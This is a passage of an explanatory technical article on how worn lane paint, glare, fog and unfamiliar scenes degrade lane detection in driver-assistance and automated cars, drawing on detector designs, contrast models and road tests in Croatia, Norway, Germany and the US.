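# How faded lane markings, poor light and changed appearance affect perception in self-driving cars

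## Sensors, perception and the ways they degrade

Perception is the part of a driving system that turns sensor data into an estimate of lanes, objects and free space. A self-driving car steers by this estimate, whether it is holding a motorway lane or carrying a passenger across a city. Ordinary conditions make the estimate less reliable, such as worn paint, low sun, a dirty lens, or a street that looks different from those in the recordings engineers used to build the software.

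### What each sensor measures

The main sensors that cars use to observe their surroundings are cameras, lidar and radar. A camera's lens focuses the scene on a chip with millions of light-sensitive pixels, and a mosaic of colour filters restricts each pixel to red, green or blue. A small processor then fills in the missing colours, suppresses noise and balances bright and dark areas to produce a grid of colour values. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026) takes its examples from the Boreas driving dataset, whose camera delivers 2448 by 2048 pixels ten times a second. Such images contain no distances, so software has to work them out from geometry, for instance from how large a car appears or how far below the horizon its wheels touch the road.

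Lidar (light detection and ranging) measures distance directly by sending out a laser pulse and timing the echo. Light travels about 30 centimetres in a nanosecond, so if the echo returns after 400 nanoseconds, the light has travelled 120 metres and the surface is 60 metres away. Some lidars measure a shift in the light's frequency instead. Many such measurements form a point cloud, a three-dimensional set of points that also records how strongly each surface returned the light. The cloud is sparse compared with a photograph. *AD$^2$* (2026) lists gaps between the layers of points and poor detection of dark or mirror-like objects among lidar's drawbacks.

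Car radar uses radio waves, typically at 77 to 79 gigahertz, to measure the range, angle and speed of whatever reflects them. Darkness has almost no effect on it, and bad weather has little. However, its picture is coarse and depends heavily on material. Metal reflects radar strongly, while wood is nearly transparent to it.

Lane markings differ from the flat road surface in colour and brightness, so a sensor must detect those differences to find them. *Collaborative Perception Datasets for Autonomous Driving* (2025) lists recognising lane markings as a strength of cameras, and the lack of colour or image information as a weakness of radar. Lidar can be of some use because paint and asphalt can reflect a laser pulse with different strength. Lane finding therefore relies mainly on the camera, which is also the sensor that depends most on good light. In *From Modality Performance to Graceful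 Degradation*, Viktor (2026) reviewed 65 studies and found that no sensor type was best overall. The ranking changed with the hardware generation, dataset, severity of the weather, range and performance measure, so the camera's dependence on light does not make it the weakest sensor overall.

### From sensor reading to steering

Lane keeping on a motorway is a simple example of how a self-driving car turns images into steering. The camera captures a frame, and a lane detector, software that estimates the position of lane lines from sensor data, outputs two curves in the image. The system converts these curves into positions on the road, in metres, using the camera's stored position and direction on the car. A planning program computes a path between the lines, and a control program steers and, where necessary, brakes to follow it. The cycle repeats with each new frame. Some newer systems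 merge several of these steps in a single network that computes a path directly from the images, but they depend on the images just as much.

An error early in the chain affects every later stage and can grow. If a knock has turned the camera one degree from its stored angle, the system will place a line 50 metres ahead almost 90 centimetres to one side of its true position. Timing errors have a similar effect. Possenti and colleagues simulate faults in which camera frames arrive between 0.1 and 0.8 seconds late, and a car at 108 kilometres an hour covers between 3 and 24 metres in that time. In both cases, the planning program receives well-formed numbers and has no independent data about the road to check them against.

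### Driver assistance and automated driving

The harm a perception error causes depends on who is responsible for catching it. In driver assistance, a human must supervise and be ready to take over at any time, whereas in automated driving the system handles the whole task, including failures, within stated limits. The engineering society SAE International divides this range into six levels in its *J3016_202104 Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021).

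| Level | SAE's name | Who watches the road | Who must respond when perception fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No driving automation | Human | Human |
| 1 | Driver assistance | Human | Human |
| 2 | Partial driving automation | Human | Human |
| 3 | Conditional driving automation | System | Human, after a request from the system |
| 4 | High driving automation | System | System |
| 5 | Full driving automation | System | System |

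Driver assistance in the wider sense covers Levels 1 and 2, along with simpler aids such as a lane-keeping function that nudges the wheel. SAE leaves this function outside its levels because it acts only for a moment and the human drives throughout. Automated driving starts at Level 3, which only partly fits the definition above because a person must still be ready to take the wheel on request. A Level 4 system needs no such person, but only within its operational design domain, meaning the roads, speeds, light and weather its makers designed it for.

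The levels describe roles, not behaviour, so a driver who stops watching the road at Level 1 is still the driver. A product's name does not change its level either. *Feds Question Using Tesla FSD in Fog or Sun Glare* quotes the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which classes Tesla's Full Self-Driving as driver assistance that relies exclusively on cameras.

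If a line has faded so much that the lane detector loses it, a driver-assistance function may switch off or the car may start to drift. An attentive driver, who may still see the line or can simply follow the car in front, corrects the steering. This safeguard works only if the driver is watching and has a few seconds to act. According to Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions*, NHTSA reviewed nine crashes, one of them fatal to a pedestrian, in which Tesla's system either did not detect that glare, fog or dust had impaired its cameras or gave no alert until immediately before the impact. Drivers who relied on that alert had little chance to intervene.

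In automated driving, there may be no one watching the road, so the system itself must detect when its perception has failed (degradation detection, covered in a later section). It must then slow down, stop or, at Level 3, request that the human take over. If it misses the failure, it does none of these. Faded lines that would only be a nuisance to an attentive driver are therefore a basic safety problem for an automated car.

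### Where degradation arises

The causes fall into four groups according to where they arise. On the road, traffic and weather wear paint away, and snow covers it. Even when the camera works perfectly and the air is clear, the image then accurately shows a road without a visible line.

Low sun causes glare. Fog scatters light and reduces contrast, the difference in brightness that separates a marking from the asphalt. According to *ObsDriveBench* (2026), in fog, rain, snow and darkness, camera images have lower contrast and more noise, lidar points become sparse and unstable, and radar is less affected but provides only coarse geometry.

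The sensor can also degrade. Mud or ice blocks the window in front of it, individual pixels die, a lidar's laser loses power with age, and vibration shifts a camera on its mount. Possenti and colleagues sort such faults by root cause into hardware, environment, calibration, software inside the sensor, and combinations of these. They call slow calibration drift insidious because the system keeps operating while the agreement between its sensors gradually worsens. In one combined fault they describe, a small crack in a lens admits moisture, and the crack and condensation together scatter light in ways that neither would alone. They derived these combinations by reasoning from the single faults, so the list covers possible combinations but does not measure how often they occur.

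Their scheme stops where data leave the sensor. The last group of causes comes later, in the learned model. Even when the road, the air and the sensor are all fine, the model can give a wrong answer because the scene is unlike its training data.

The safety standard ISO 26262 covers hazards caused by malfunctions, such as a dead pixel array or crashed sensor software. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise without a malfunction, because the system's abilities are inadequate for the situation. Fog and most problems with lane markings fall under ISO 21448.

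### Missing information and unfamiliar appearance

Checking whether the sensor data still contain the evidence for the right answer is more useful for finding a fix than knowing where the problem arose.

Information loss is degradation in which the sensor data no longer contain the information the system needs. If traffic has worn a lane line away entirely, the camera pixels where it used to be show only asphalt, and no amount of training will let the system detect the line from them. The system must either use other evidence, such as the road edge, the paths of other cars, a second sensor or a stored map, or drive more cautiously.

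Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it receives in use. For example, a lane detector trained only on images of white and yellow lines may ignore a clean, intact line in bright blue, even though the camera records it clearly and a human driver would follow it. More varied training data could fix this failure, but a better camera would not.

When a model misses a lane line, showing the same image to a careful person is a rough test of whether the image or the model is at fault. If the person can point to the line, the information is in the image and the fault lies with the model. A person's failure to find the line doesn't prove that the information is missing, because software can sometimes use differences in brightness that are too faint for the eye.

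Many real conditions, such as fog, both remove information and make what remains look unfamiliar. In May 2016 a Tesla Model S in Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance mode, hit a white trailer in a fatal crash. MLSysBook's *Robust AI*, a chapter in an online textbook on machine learning systems, attributes the crash to a failure to distinguish the trailer from a bright sky, which suggests that the image had little contrast. But a trailer broadside across the road is also rare in most driving footage, and a model trained on more examples might have detected it despite the low contrast.

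### Training data and scores

A learned model contains a very large number of adjustable values, which are set using only the examples in its training data. During training, a program runs the model on example images, compares its outputs with the correct answers, called labels, and gradually adjusts the values until the outputs are close to the labels. For lane detection, a label is usually a set of curves that trace the lines in the image.

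Popular training sets for lane detection have clear gaps in the places and conditions they cover. *Datasets for Lane Detection in Autonomous Driving* (Gamerdinger, Teufel and Bringmann, 2025) reviews 20 public datasets. TuSimple, a widely used benchmark, provides 3,626 labelled training frames from US highways in good weather. CULane has 133,235 frames, but all come from Beijing and only about a fifth were taken at night. SnowyLane, a 2025 set of 80,000 computer-generated frames, was the first to include snow-covered roads. A detector trained only on TuSimple has therefore had no examples of wet city streets at night or lane markings under snow.

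Researchers measure a detector on labelled images that they kept out of training. Precision is the share of its detections that are right. Recall is the share of the true lines that it found. Suppose that a test set contains 90 lines. Detector A outputs 60 lines, of which 54 are right, so its precision is 54/60 = 0.90 and its recall is 54/90 = 0.60. Detector B outputs 135 lines, of which 81 are right, which gives a precision of 0.60 and a recall of 0.90. The F1 score combines the two figures as their harmonic mean:

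F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Both detectors have an F1 score of 2 × 0.90 × 0.60 / 1.50 = 0.72, but they would behave very differently on the road. Detector A misses 36 lines and reports 6 that don't exist, so a lane-keeping function built on it would often be unavailable. Detector B misses only 9 but reports 54 that don't exist, and a car may steer by one of these. An F1 score also doesn't show whether the errors are scattered over a long drive or all fall within one badly worn kilometre. If the test images come from the same sunny highways as the training images, a high score is evidence only of how well the detector works on sunny highways.

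### Why a learned system can fail without an error message

Conventional software often fails visibly. If a file is missing or a value is out of range, a check catches the problem and the program stops with a message. According to MLSysBook, a perception model that makes an error, such as misclassifying a truck as sky, keeps running without reporting it.

A perception model applies a fixed sequence of multiplications and additions to a grid of numbers, and any grid of the right size will work. An image of dense fog therefore produces an answer in the same format as an image of a clear road, without triggering an error as an attempt to open a missing file would.

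Most models output a confidence score with each answer, but the score is an unreliable warning of error because it comes from the same calculation as the answer. A typical classifier with the categories "lane line", "kerb" and "shadow" divides 100 per cent among these three, with no share set aside for anything else, so it has to classify a strip of fresh tar as one of them and may well label it a lane line at 95 per cent. Training pushes the scores towards sensible values on images like the training images but hardly constrains them on other images, where a warning would be most useful.

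## How a camera system finds its lane, and how worn paint breaks it

Research on lane detection began in the mid-1980s, long before learned models could do the job. Engineers wrote the early detectors by hand, so we can inspect each step at which a worn line can be lost. Learned detectors are more accurate but harder to inspect, and they also have to join scattered patches of paint into a line.

### The classical route

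A painted line is brighter than the road, so brightness changes sharply at both sides of the line. Edge detection compares each pixel with its neighbours and marks it if the difference exceeds a threshold. Some of these edge pixels come from paint, and others from cracks, shadows and cars.

The Hough transform picks out the straight lines in this scatter. Any straight line in an image has a direction, given by an angle θ, and a distance r from the corner of the image. Every pixel (x, y) on the line satisfies

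r = x cos θ + y sin θ

Each edge pixel votes for every combination of r and θ whose line passes through it. Pixels on the same line share one combination, which appears as a peak in the vote count. Three dashes with bare road between them still vote for the same line, so the gaps lower the peak but don't split it.

*Real time Detection of Lane Markers in Urban Streets* (Aly, 2014) describes a complete detector of this type. The program converts the camera image into a top view of 160 by 120 pixels, in which lane lines appear upright as long as the road is flat and the car is roughly parallel to its lane. A filter then brings out bright strips about 7.5 centimetres wide on a darker background and smooths them over about a metre along the road. The program keeps the strongest 2.5 per cent of the filtered pixels and adds up their values in each column. This is a simplified Hough transform, which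 works because the lines are upright. Around each peak in the column totals, the program repeatedly fits a smooth curve to randomly chosen points and keeps the curve with the highest score. Curves score higher if they pass through bright pixels and lower if they are short or strongly bent. Finally, the program extends the curve at both ends until it finds no further peak in brightness.

The smoothing bridges chips in the paint, while the column sums and the fitted curve connect separate dashes. The 2.5 per cent rule helps less on a worn road, because it passes about 480 of the 19,200 pixels however faint they are. If the paint is fainter than a nearby crack or kerb, many of those pixels will come from the crack or kerb instead. Aly tested the program on 1,224 frames from urban streets. It found 96 per cent of the boundaries of the car's own lane, but in one of the four clips its false positive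 rate was 38 per cent, mainly because it mistook the kerb for a lane line where the road had no painted line on the right.

Aly's program treats every frame separately. Many systems add tracking, which uses the last known position of the line and the car's own motion to predict where the line should be now. A common update rule is

new position = predicted position + K × (measured position − predicted position)

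where K lies between 0 and 1. A clear measurement gets a K near 1. If the detector finds nothing, K is 0 and the prediction carries the line forward.

Chowdhury, Yeruvasu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Deep Learning-Based Road Lane Quality Assessment from Egocentric Dashcam Video* that methods based on edges and the Hough transform remain sensitive to shadows, changing light and worn markings. Much of the trouble comes from the thresholds, because a threshold low enough to let in worn paint also lets in cracks and the edges of shadows.

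### How learned detectors fill the gaps

A learned detector replaces the hand-written filters with a neural network trained on labelled images. *Benchmarking the Robustness of Autonomous Driving to Environmental Illusions* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) sorts these detectors into five families: segmentation, row-wise classification, anchors, parametric curves, and methods that find separate points on a line and then group them. The detectors usually take a single colour image as input. The families differ in how they represent a line, and therefore in how they continue it across bare road.

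Segmentation labels every pixel. *Spatial As Deep* (Pan, Shi and colleagues, 2017) describes a detector that outputs four maps, one for each of four lane lines, showing the probability that each pixel belongs to that line. A small extra network estimates the probability that each line exists. If this is above 0.5, the program takes the most likely pixel in every twentieth row and joins these points with a smooth curve. To fill gaps, the detector passes information from row to row and column to column in all four directions, so a clear piece of line near the car raises the probabilities on a bare stretch further ahead. An ordinary network without this step tended to leave the line in pieces.

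Row-wise classification needs far less computation. Qin, Wang and Li (2020), in *Ultra Fast Structure-aware Deep Lane Detection*, divide selected rows of the image into 100 or 150 cells and add one option for "no line in this row". For each line and row, the network picks one option, using features from the whole image. By their estimate this takes about 17,000 calculations, against 1.15 million for segmentation. During training they also compute a position for each row as a probability-weighted mean of the cells and penalise the quantity

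(Loc_j − Loc_j+1) − (Loc_j+1 − Loc_j+2)

where Loc_j is the line's position in row j. This quantity is zero for a straight line, so the network learns to continue lines straight across a gap. A second penalty discourages jumps between neighbouring rows. Both are sensible on a motorway and less so where roadworks shift the lane abruptly. *GFSR* (2026) adds that a single position per row limits this approach where lines curve in complex ways or change their layout, as they do at a fork.

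Anchor-based detectors start with a stock of ready-made straight lines across the image. Tabelini, Berriel and colleagues (2020), in *Keep your Eyes on the Lane*, define 2,782 such anchors, each with a starting point on the image border and an angle, and keep the 1,000 or so that match real lines most often in the training data. For each anchor, the network outputs the probability of a lane line nearby, its length and a row of sideways offsets that bend the anchor onto the line. It fills gaps by comparison with other anchors:

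global features of anchor i = Σ w_ij × (local features of anchor j)

The network computes the weights w_ij from the image, and they add up to 1 over all the other anchors. A clear line on the left can therefore help the network place a worn one on the right. But because the network relies on common anchors, a temporary lane that crosses the road at an unusual angle may have no anchor close to it.

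Parametric methods describe a whole line with a few numbers. The network in Tabelini, Berriel and colleagues (2020), in *PolyLaneNet*, outputs one polynomial per line, such as x = ay³ + by² + cy + d. A formula of this kind has no gaps, so it crosses bare road automatically. Its weakness was a strong bias towards straight lanes, which Tabelini and colleagues link to the scarcity of sharp curves in training data. Feng, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Efficient Lane Detection via Curve Modeling*, use a Bézier curve instead, whose shape depends on four control points in the image:

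B(t) = (1 − t)³P₀ + 3(1 − t)²tP₁ + 3(1 − t)t²P₂ + t³P₃

As t runs from 0 to 1, B(t) moves along the line. The network also combines the image features with a mirrored copy, because lane lines usually come in pairs. Heat maps of the image areas that most affected the output suggest that the network uses clear paint and cars on the opposite side to place a badly marked line. But every point on the curve depends on the same few numbers, so a small error in one of them moves much of the line. *Effective and Low-cost Lane-based Map Localization for Vehicle-Centric Route Generation* (2026) rates curve-based methods as less stable than anchor-based and row-wise ones for this reason.

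Detectors in all four families infer some of their output from context, and the training labels encourage this. Annotators for Pan and colleagues' CULane dataset drew lines through stretches where a car hid the paint or traffic had worn it away. A detector trained on these labels learns to output a line on bare asphalt. Drivers would often want this, but the curve sent to the planning program doesn't indicate whether it came from paint or context.

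### What wear does to the image

Road markings are a thin layer of paint or plastic on a rough surface. Tyres grind it off the raised stones first and leave remnants in the hollows, while snow ploughs scrape off larger pieces. Glass beads in the marking's surface reflect headlight beams back to the car. When the beads come loose, a line can look white by day but dull at night.

A simple mixture model shows how this changes the image. Suppose that a fraction f of the paint remains and that each pixel averages over many small patches of paint and bare road. The brightness, or luminance, of the marking is then

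L_marking = f × L_paint + (1 − f) × L_road

Luminance contrast is the difference between marking and road divided by the brightness of the road. Substituting the mixture gives

contrast = (L_marking − L_road) / L_road = f × (L_paint − L_road) / L_road

Contrast is therefore proportional to the amount of paint that remains. If the paint is three times as bright as the road, the contrast is 2.0 when the line is new and 0.5 when a quarter of the paint is left. On a road with a pixel value of 60, the new line has a value of 180 and the worn line has a value of 90.

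Whether a difference of 30 is enough depends on how much the road itself varies. Suppose, for illustration, that pavement texture varies by 6 units from pixel to pixel and camera noise by 3 units in daylight. Independent variations combine as the root of the sum of their squares, which gives 6.7 units, so the worn line's difference of 30 is about 4.5 times the variation, and the new line's is 18 times. In dim light, with camera noise of 18 units, the total variation is 19 units and the worn line's difference is only 1.6 times that. A single pixel is then poor evidence, but a detector that averages 100 pixels along the line cuts independent variation to a tenth and can still find the line. Longer unbroken paint gives the detector more pixels to average. Consistent with this, Minnesota Transportation Research's *pavement markings to support automated vehicles* (2025) found that cameras detected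 markings better at night when stripes were longer and gaps shorter.

Averaging along the road doesn't remove patterns that run in the same direction. A band of asphalt 20 per cent brighter than its surroundings has a contrast of 0.2, the same as a line with a tenth of its paint left, and averaging strengthens both equally. A very worn line may therefore be detectable in principle but still hard to tell from a stripe that isn't a lane marking.

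Contrast depends on the road surface as much as on the paint. On pale concrete, paint might be only 1.5 times as bright as the road, which gives a new line a contrast of 0.5. The line on dark asphalt falls to that level only after losing three quarters of its paint. The model also leaves out any loss of brightness in the remaining paint, so it overestimates the contrast of dirty or discoloured markings.

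Its other assumption, that a pixel averages many patches, holds better far from the car than close to it. Suppose a camera has 1,280 pixels across a 90-degree view, as in the simulations by Zhang and colleagues, and sits 1.5 metres above the road. At 10 metres, one pixel covers about 1.6 centimetres across the road and 10 centimetres along it. At 50 metres, it covers about 8 centimetres across and 2.6 metres along. The same worn line therefore appears as bright fragments with gaps near the car and as a faint, fairly even strip in the distance.

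Chowdhury and colleagues measure these two effects separately in dashcam images from Texas. One score reflects the contrast between line and road. The other, a continuity score, is the total length of the straight segments found by a Hough transform divided by the number of edge pixels, so broken lines score low. In a small test with 50 images, the continuity score agreed fairly well with a human ranking of line quality (a rank correlation of 0.73). Both scores use only the pixels that a segmentation network has marked as lane line, so a line the network missed can't be scored.

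### Three failures and their effect on steering

Worn paint can cause the detector to miss a line, detect a false one or pick up a real line that belongs to another path. A simple lane-keeping function steers toward the midpoint between the left and right lines, and each failure shifts that midpoint differently. The examples below assume a car 1.8 metres wide, centred in a lane 3.5 metres wide, which leaves 85 centimetres on each side.

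If the detector finds no line on one side, the system can use the other line and an assumed lane width. This works until the lane widens or narrows. If both lines vanish, the system has to hand over control, rely on other cues or continue on its last estimate. Suppose it drives straight on at 108 kilometres an hour as the road enters a gentle curve with a radius of 1,000 metres. After d metres, the car has moved sideways by about d²/(2 × 1,000) metres relative to the lane. It uses up its 85-centimetre margin after 41 metres, or 1.4 seconds. On a straight road, the same loss might go unnoticed.

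A false line is often the more dangerous error because the system keeps steering normally. A detector can mistake tar seams, tyre tracks, shadows and partly removed old markings for lane lines. Zhang and colleagues describe how sunlight shining through a railing casts light stripes on the road that closely resemble paint. If a detector mistakes a seam 60 centimetres inside the right-hand line for the line itself, the calculated midpoint of the lane moves 30 centimetres to the left and the car follows. The car would stay in its lane, but with less room on the left. A diagonal seam is worse because the midpoint keeps moving.

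Zhang and colleagues tested this chain from image to steering with OpenPilot, an open-source driver-assistance system, in a driving simulator. They counted it as a failure when the car moved more than 28.5 centimetres sideways within 2.5 seconds. With road damage such as cracks, repairs or tyre marks, this happened in 92 per cent of frames, and in the tyre-mark scenario the car hit a wall. Yet in their separate test of seven lane detectors on still images, road damage lowered accuracy by an average of 2.6 percentage points, less than any other type of disturbance. The figures aren't directly comparable, because the two tests used different software and the driving test covered only eight scenarios. But they fit the mechanism, since a few wrong points where the car is about to steer barely lower an average score and can still take the car out of its lane.

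They also used an anchor-based detector to steer a small two-wheeled robot around a model road. The robot completed 32 of 40 runs without added disturbances and 9 of 40 with artificial shadows or damaged surfaces. It chose between left, straight and right only once every half second, so a real car with smoother control and tracking might recover from errors that stopped the robot.

The third failure can occur even if every detected line is real. At a motorway exit, the dashes between the through lane and the exit may have worn away while the solid edge line, which curves into the exit, is still bright. The detector correctly reports the edge line, but a car staying on the motorway should not follow it. If the edge line turns away at four degrees, it is 2.1 metres from its old course after 30 metres, a distance the car covers in one second at 108 kilometres an hour. Tracking does little to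 prevent the error because the line moves smoothly from frame to frame. To avoid it, the system must work out which lane the line bounds and whether the car's planned route takes the exit. More sensitive paint detection helps only if it picks up the worn dashes.

### Cues that can replace paint

Drivers on an unmarked country road keep their place by looking at the verge, other cars and the shape of the road ahead. Software can use similar evidence to find a lane line that the camera can't see. Qin and colleagues list other lane lines, road shape and the direction of cars as useful clues. *CLRNet* (2022) addresses the same problem by relating the features of each possible lane line to all the pixels in the image.

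The road edge is the most direct substitute for a worn lane line. A kerb or the border between asphalt and grass often runs parallel to the lane, and Aly argues that it was no real problem when his program mistook kerbs for lane lines, since the kerb does bound the lane. That is reasonable where the lane extends to the kerb, but if there is a parking bay, a bus stop or a hard shoulder in between, a car that treats the kerb as its lane line will steer too far towards the side of the road. The kerb also stops following the lane at a junction, where it bends into the side street.

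Vehicles ahead show where other drivers think the lane is, and they remain visible when every marking is worn away or covered by snow. But a car ahead may be changing lanes, leaving the motorway or drifting, and a system that follows it will copy the movement. A system can also mistake a row of parked cars for the edge of a lane.

Previous frames are useful when the paint briefly disappears. A line that was clear 20 metres back probably continues, and a tracker can carry it across the gap. Learned detectors can also use earlier frames. *Robust Lane Detection from Continuous Driving Scenes Using Deep Neural Networks* (2019) describes a network that takes several consecutive frames as input. Old frames become less useful as the car travels further, and they stop being useful where the lane splits or shifts. Tracking also preserves mistakes. If the system has treated a tar seam as the lane line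 for two seconds, it will favour the seam in the next frame and may overlook the faint real line beside it.

When one lane line is too worn to detect, a camera system can estimate the lane's direction from the opposite line, and its position too if the lane width is known. This method gives wrong results where the width changes, such as at a merge.

Combining the cues helps most when they fail for different reasons, but many fail for the same reason. Where roadworks have moved the lane sideways, the kerb, the opposite line and the last few frames may all still indicate the old path, while only the cars ahead show the new one. A detector that treats agreement between cues as confirmation would then be confident in the wrong path.

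### End-to-end driving models

An end-to-end driving model is a single network that turns images into a path or steering command, and it may not output lane lines. If it is trained on recordings of human driving, those recordings show how people steered where the paint was gone, so nobody has to label an invisible line. The model can also use any cue in the image that helped to predict the driver's path, including cues that engineers would not have thought to program.

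The model still depends on the image, however, and false lines can mislead it too. Zhang and colleagues tested LMDrive, a 2024 driving model built on a vision-language model, which processes images and text together. In the same simulator and by the same 28.5-centimetre criterion, it failed in 77.5 per cent of cases with shadows, road damage and similar disturbances, and in 11.25 per cent without them. In one scenario with a railing, the car left its path and hit the roadside.

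Their tests of related models on written questions about driving scenes showed much smaller effects. Disturbances lowered the average score for correct answers by about 2 percentage points, and shadows, the worst disturbance for conventional lane detectors, by only 0.6. But when vision-language models drove a small four-wheeled vehicle on the model road, completed runs fell from 23 of 40 to 4 of 40. The models' commands often sounded plausible but were wrong for the situation. A model can therefore answer questions about a shaded road almost as well as a clear one and still steer badly on it. Zhang and colleagues leave tests on more production vehicles to future work, so these results show that the weakness exists in end-to-end models, but not how common it is in commercial ones.

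Errors are also harder to trace in an end-to-end model. With a separate lane detector, an engineer can overlay its output on the recorded image and see that the car followed a tar seam. The system can also hand over control when the detector finds no line. An end-to-end model normally produces a path for every frame, even when no paint is visible. Developers can add a lane-line output for monitoring, but the path may depend on other features of the image, so a correct line doesn't guarantee that the car is following it.

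## What road tests show about worn lane markings

In the mixture model from the previous section, a line's contrast falls in proportion to the paint it loses. Detection may not fall at the same rate, because a detector can work well until contrast drops to some limit and often fail below it. Researchers have looked for that limit on public roads and test tracks, and their results differ widely.

### Two results that seem to conflict

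The American Society of Civil Engineers (ASCE) summarises a study in which Nicolette Formosa, Mohammed Quddus and colleagues drove a sensor-equipped car on live motorways and at a controlled motorway facility, where they altered the appearance of the lines. The car's own lane departure warning, which alerts a driver who drifts over a line, was accurate more than 95 per cent of the time when the lines were faded by 50 per cent, and 54 per cent of the time when they were faded by 75 per cent.

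In a test-track experiment, however, a machine-vision system detected every line by day and night on a dry road. The researchers had made the lines in conditions from very good to extremely worn. They therefore questioned whether the minimum values that other studies propose for markings are relevant.

The two teams described wear differently. The test-track team measured indicators of each line's wear and its contrast with the surrounding road. The summary of the motorway study gives fading as a percentage, which could mean missing paint, lost brightness or something else. An "extremely worn" line on the test track may therefore have had more contrast than a line "faded by 75 per cent" on the motorway.

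If the percentage is the share of paint that has gone, the line in the previous section's example, which has a contrast of 2.0 when new, would have a contrast of 1.0 at 50 per cent fading and 0.5 at 75 per cent. A detector that needs a contrast of about 0.7 would easily detect the line at 50 per cent fading but often miss it at 75 per cent. Both results can be right if the most worn line on the test track still had more contrast than the system tested there needed.

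The systems also had different purposes. A lane departure warning that sounds at every tar seam would annoy drivers, so its makers have reason to suppress uncertain detections, whereas an experimental system can report them. A dry test track is likely to have fewer seams, old markings and other cars than a motorway, so detecting every real line on the track doesn't show that a system would avoid false ones in traffic.

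### Night tests in Croatia and Norway

At night, a line's brightness depends mostly on how well its glass beads reflect headlight beams back toward the car. Road engineers call this retroreflectivity and measure it in millicandelas per square metre per lux, the unit used for all retroreflectivity figures below.

Babić, Babić and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of Road Marking Retroreflectivity on Machine Vision in Dry Conditions*, compared retroreflectivity with camera detection on four rural roads in Croatia, with funding from the University of Zagreb. One vehicle carried a retroreflectometer, an instrument that shines light on the line and measures how much comes back. The other, a BMW, carried a Mobileye 630, a camera system that drivers can add to a car. The researchers covered 120.8 kilometres on one dry, clear night in September 2020 and studied only the centre line, which was white and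 15 centimetres wide. They averaged both sets of readings over 50-metre intervals, which gave 2,150 data points.

Mobileye rates its own detections from 0 (nothing detected) to 3 (high confidence). The rating was 3 in 63 per cent of intervals and 0 in 8 per cent. Where retroreflectivity was below 100, the camera typically tracked the line for 22 metres ahead, compared with 43 to 44 metres on brighter lines. At 80 kilometres an hour, the top speed in the test, a car covers those distances in about one second and two seconds respectively. Above 100, higher retroreflectivity did not increase the distance further.

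Babić and colleagues derived two thresholds from these data. Retroreflectivity was at least 54.5 in 95 per cent of the intervals rated 2 or 3, and at least 88.5 in 95 per cent of those rated 3. They recommend at least 100 at all times, because rain, glare and other traffic would make detection harder than it was that night.

The lower threshold only roughly separates good lines from bad ones. Of the 1,856 intervals at or above 54.5, 9 per cent had a rating below 2, while 30 per cent of the 294 intervals below it had a rating of 2 or 3. Retroreflectivity was zero in 12.6 per cent of all intervals. If some of these had no paint at all, the camera had no line to detect, and including them makes the link between retroreflectivity and detection look stronger than it is for worn lines.

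A Norwegian test put more emphasis on contrast. In *Using ADAS to Future-Proof Roads*, Storsæter, Pitera and McCormack (2021) mounted a retroreflectometer on a 2018 car and obtained the output of the car's lane departure warning from its manufacturer. They drove 200 kilometres of motorways and county roads by day and night, on dry asphalt. The Norwegian Public Roads Administration funded the work. In 92 to 98 per cent of cases, a statistical model that used retroreflectivity, contrast, speed and ambient light correctly predicted whether the car had detected the right-hand edge line.

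In this model, each additional unit of contrast multiplied the odds of detection by about 1.6 to 1.7, while each additional unit of retroreflectivity barely changed them. Storsæter and colleagues conclude that contrast matters more, but the Norwegian results are weaker evidence against retroreflectivity than they first appear, because one unit is a tiny step on a scale that runs into the hundreds. If each unit raised the odds by only 1 per cent, 100 units would multiply them by 2.7. The team's search for thresholds also weakens the case against retroreflectivity, since both measures helped to separate detected from undetected lines at night and neither helped much by day.

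The measures can leave out a lot. On one stretch of county road, the car detected the edge line many times by day but never at night, although the weather was the same and the drives were a day apart. The researchers found some oncoming traffic in their videos, but not enough to explain the complete loss of detection.

Storsæter and colleagues also describe an earlier Swedish test by Lundkvist and Fors with a Volvo S80. On main roads, its lane departure warning detected about 99 per cent of lines by day and on dry nights, and 92 per cent on wet nights. On secondary roads the daytime rate was 80 per cent, which Lundkvist and Fors attributed to worn or dirty markings. This result is useful because the lines hadn't been altered for the experiment.

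### Why a bright line by day may not help a camera

For daylight, road engineers use a different measure, the luminance coefficient under diffuse illumination (Qd). It measures how bright a marking looks to a driver when light falls on it from all directions, as under an overcast sky. In *Machine detectability of road markings analysed with classical image processing techniques*, Biermeier, Kemper and colleagues (2025) tested whether either standard measure predicts what a sensor records. They drove a car with a camera and a lidar over nine 100-metre segments of a German motorway, in dry and moist conditions by day and in dry and wet conditions at night.

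The researchers outlined the markings in the images by hand, at distances of 10 to 30 metres, and calculated how strongly each one stood out. They did not use a commercial lane detector. Their method is transparent, but it measures how easy a line should be to find, not whether a production car finds it.

At night, retroreflectivity predicted the camera contrast of white markings well, accounting for 76 to 91 per cent of the variation between markings, depending on marking type and whether the road was wet. By day, Qd did not reliably predict camera contrast. Among the flat markings, the one with the highest Qd contrast (2.75) had a camera contrast of only 0.55, while the one with the lowest (0.86) had a camera contrast of 0.76.

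Biermeier and colleagues suspect that the camera's pixels saturate. A pixel has a maximum value, which is 255 in an ordinary 8-bit image. If one line would need a value of 270 and a brighter one 400, the camera records both as 255, so the difference in brightness is lost and camera settings matter more than paint.

Qd may still be useful for worn lines. None of the lines in the sample was due for replacement by this measure, since the lowest value was 124 and German guidelines recommend renewal at 104. The sample also included only 14 white markings. Storsæter and colleagues cite another study in which a Mobileye system detected lines better when Qd was above 135, which suggests that the measure can be informative with other lines or cameras.

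The funding is another reason for caution. Germany's Federal Highway Research Institute paid for part of the measurements, but SWARCO, a maker of road markings, paid for the test drives and employs one of the researchers. The Croatian test independently supports the night result, but the daytime result needs to be repeated with more worn lines and without industry funding.

### Production cars in Minnesota and Connecticut

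Tests with several production cars show how worn lines affect functions that drivers use. *Assessing Pavement Markings for Automated Vehicle Readiness* (Pike, Shirinzad and colleagues, 2024) reports tests on a closed course and a highway in Texas, and on a road with specially painted test lines and in 37 test areas in Minnesota. The Minnesota Department of Transportation and the state's Local Road Research Board sponsored the work. Around Minneapolis, the researchers used a newer Mobileye system, the EyeQ4, and four 2022 cars (a Ford Explorer, a Tesla Model Y, a Toyota RAV4 and a Toyota 4Runner).

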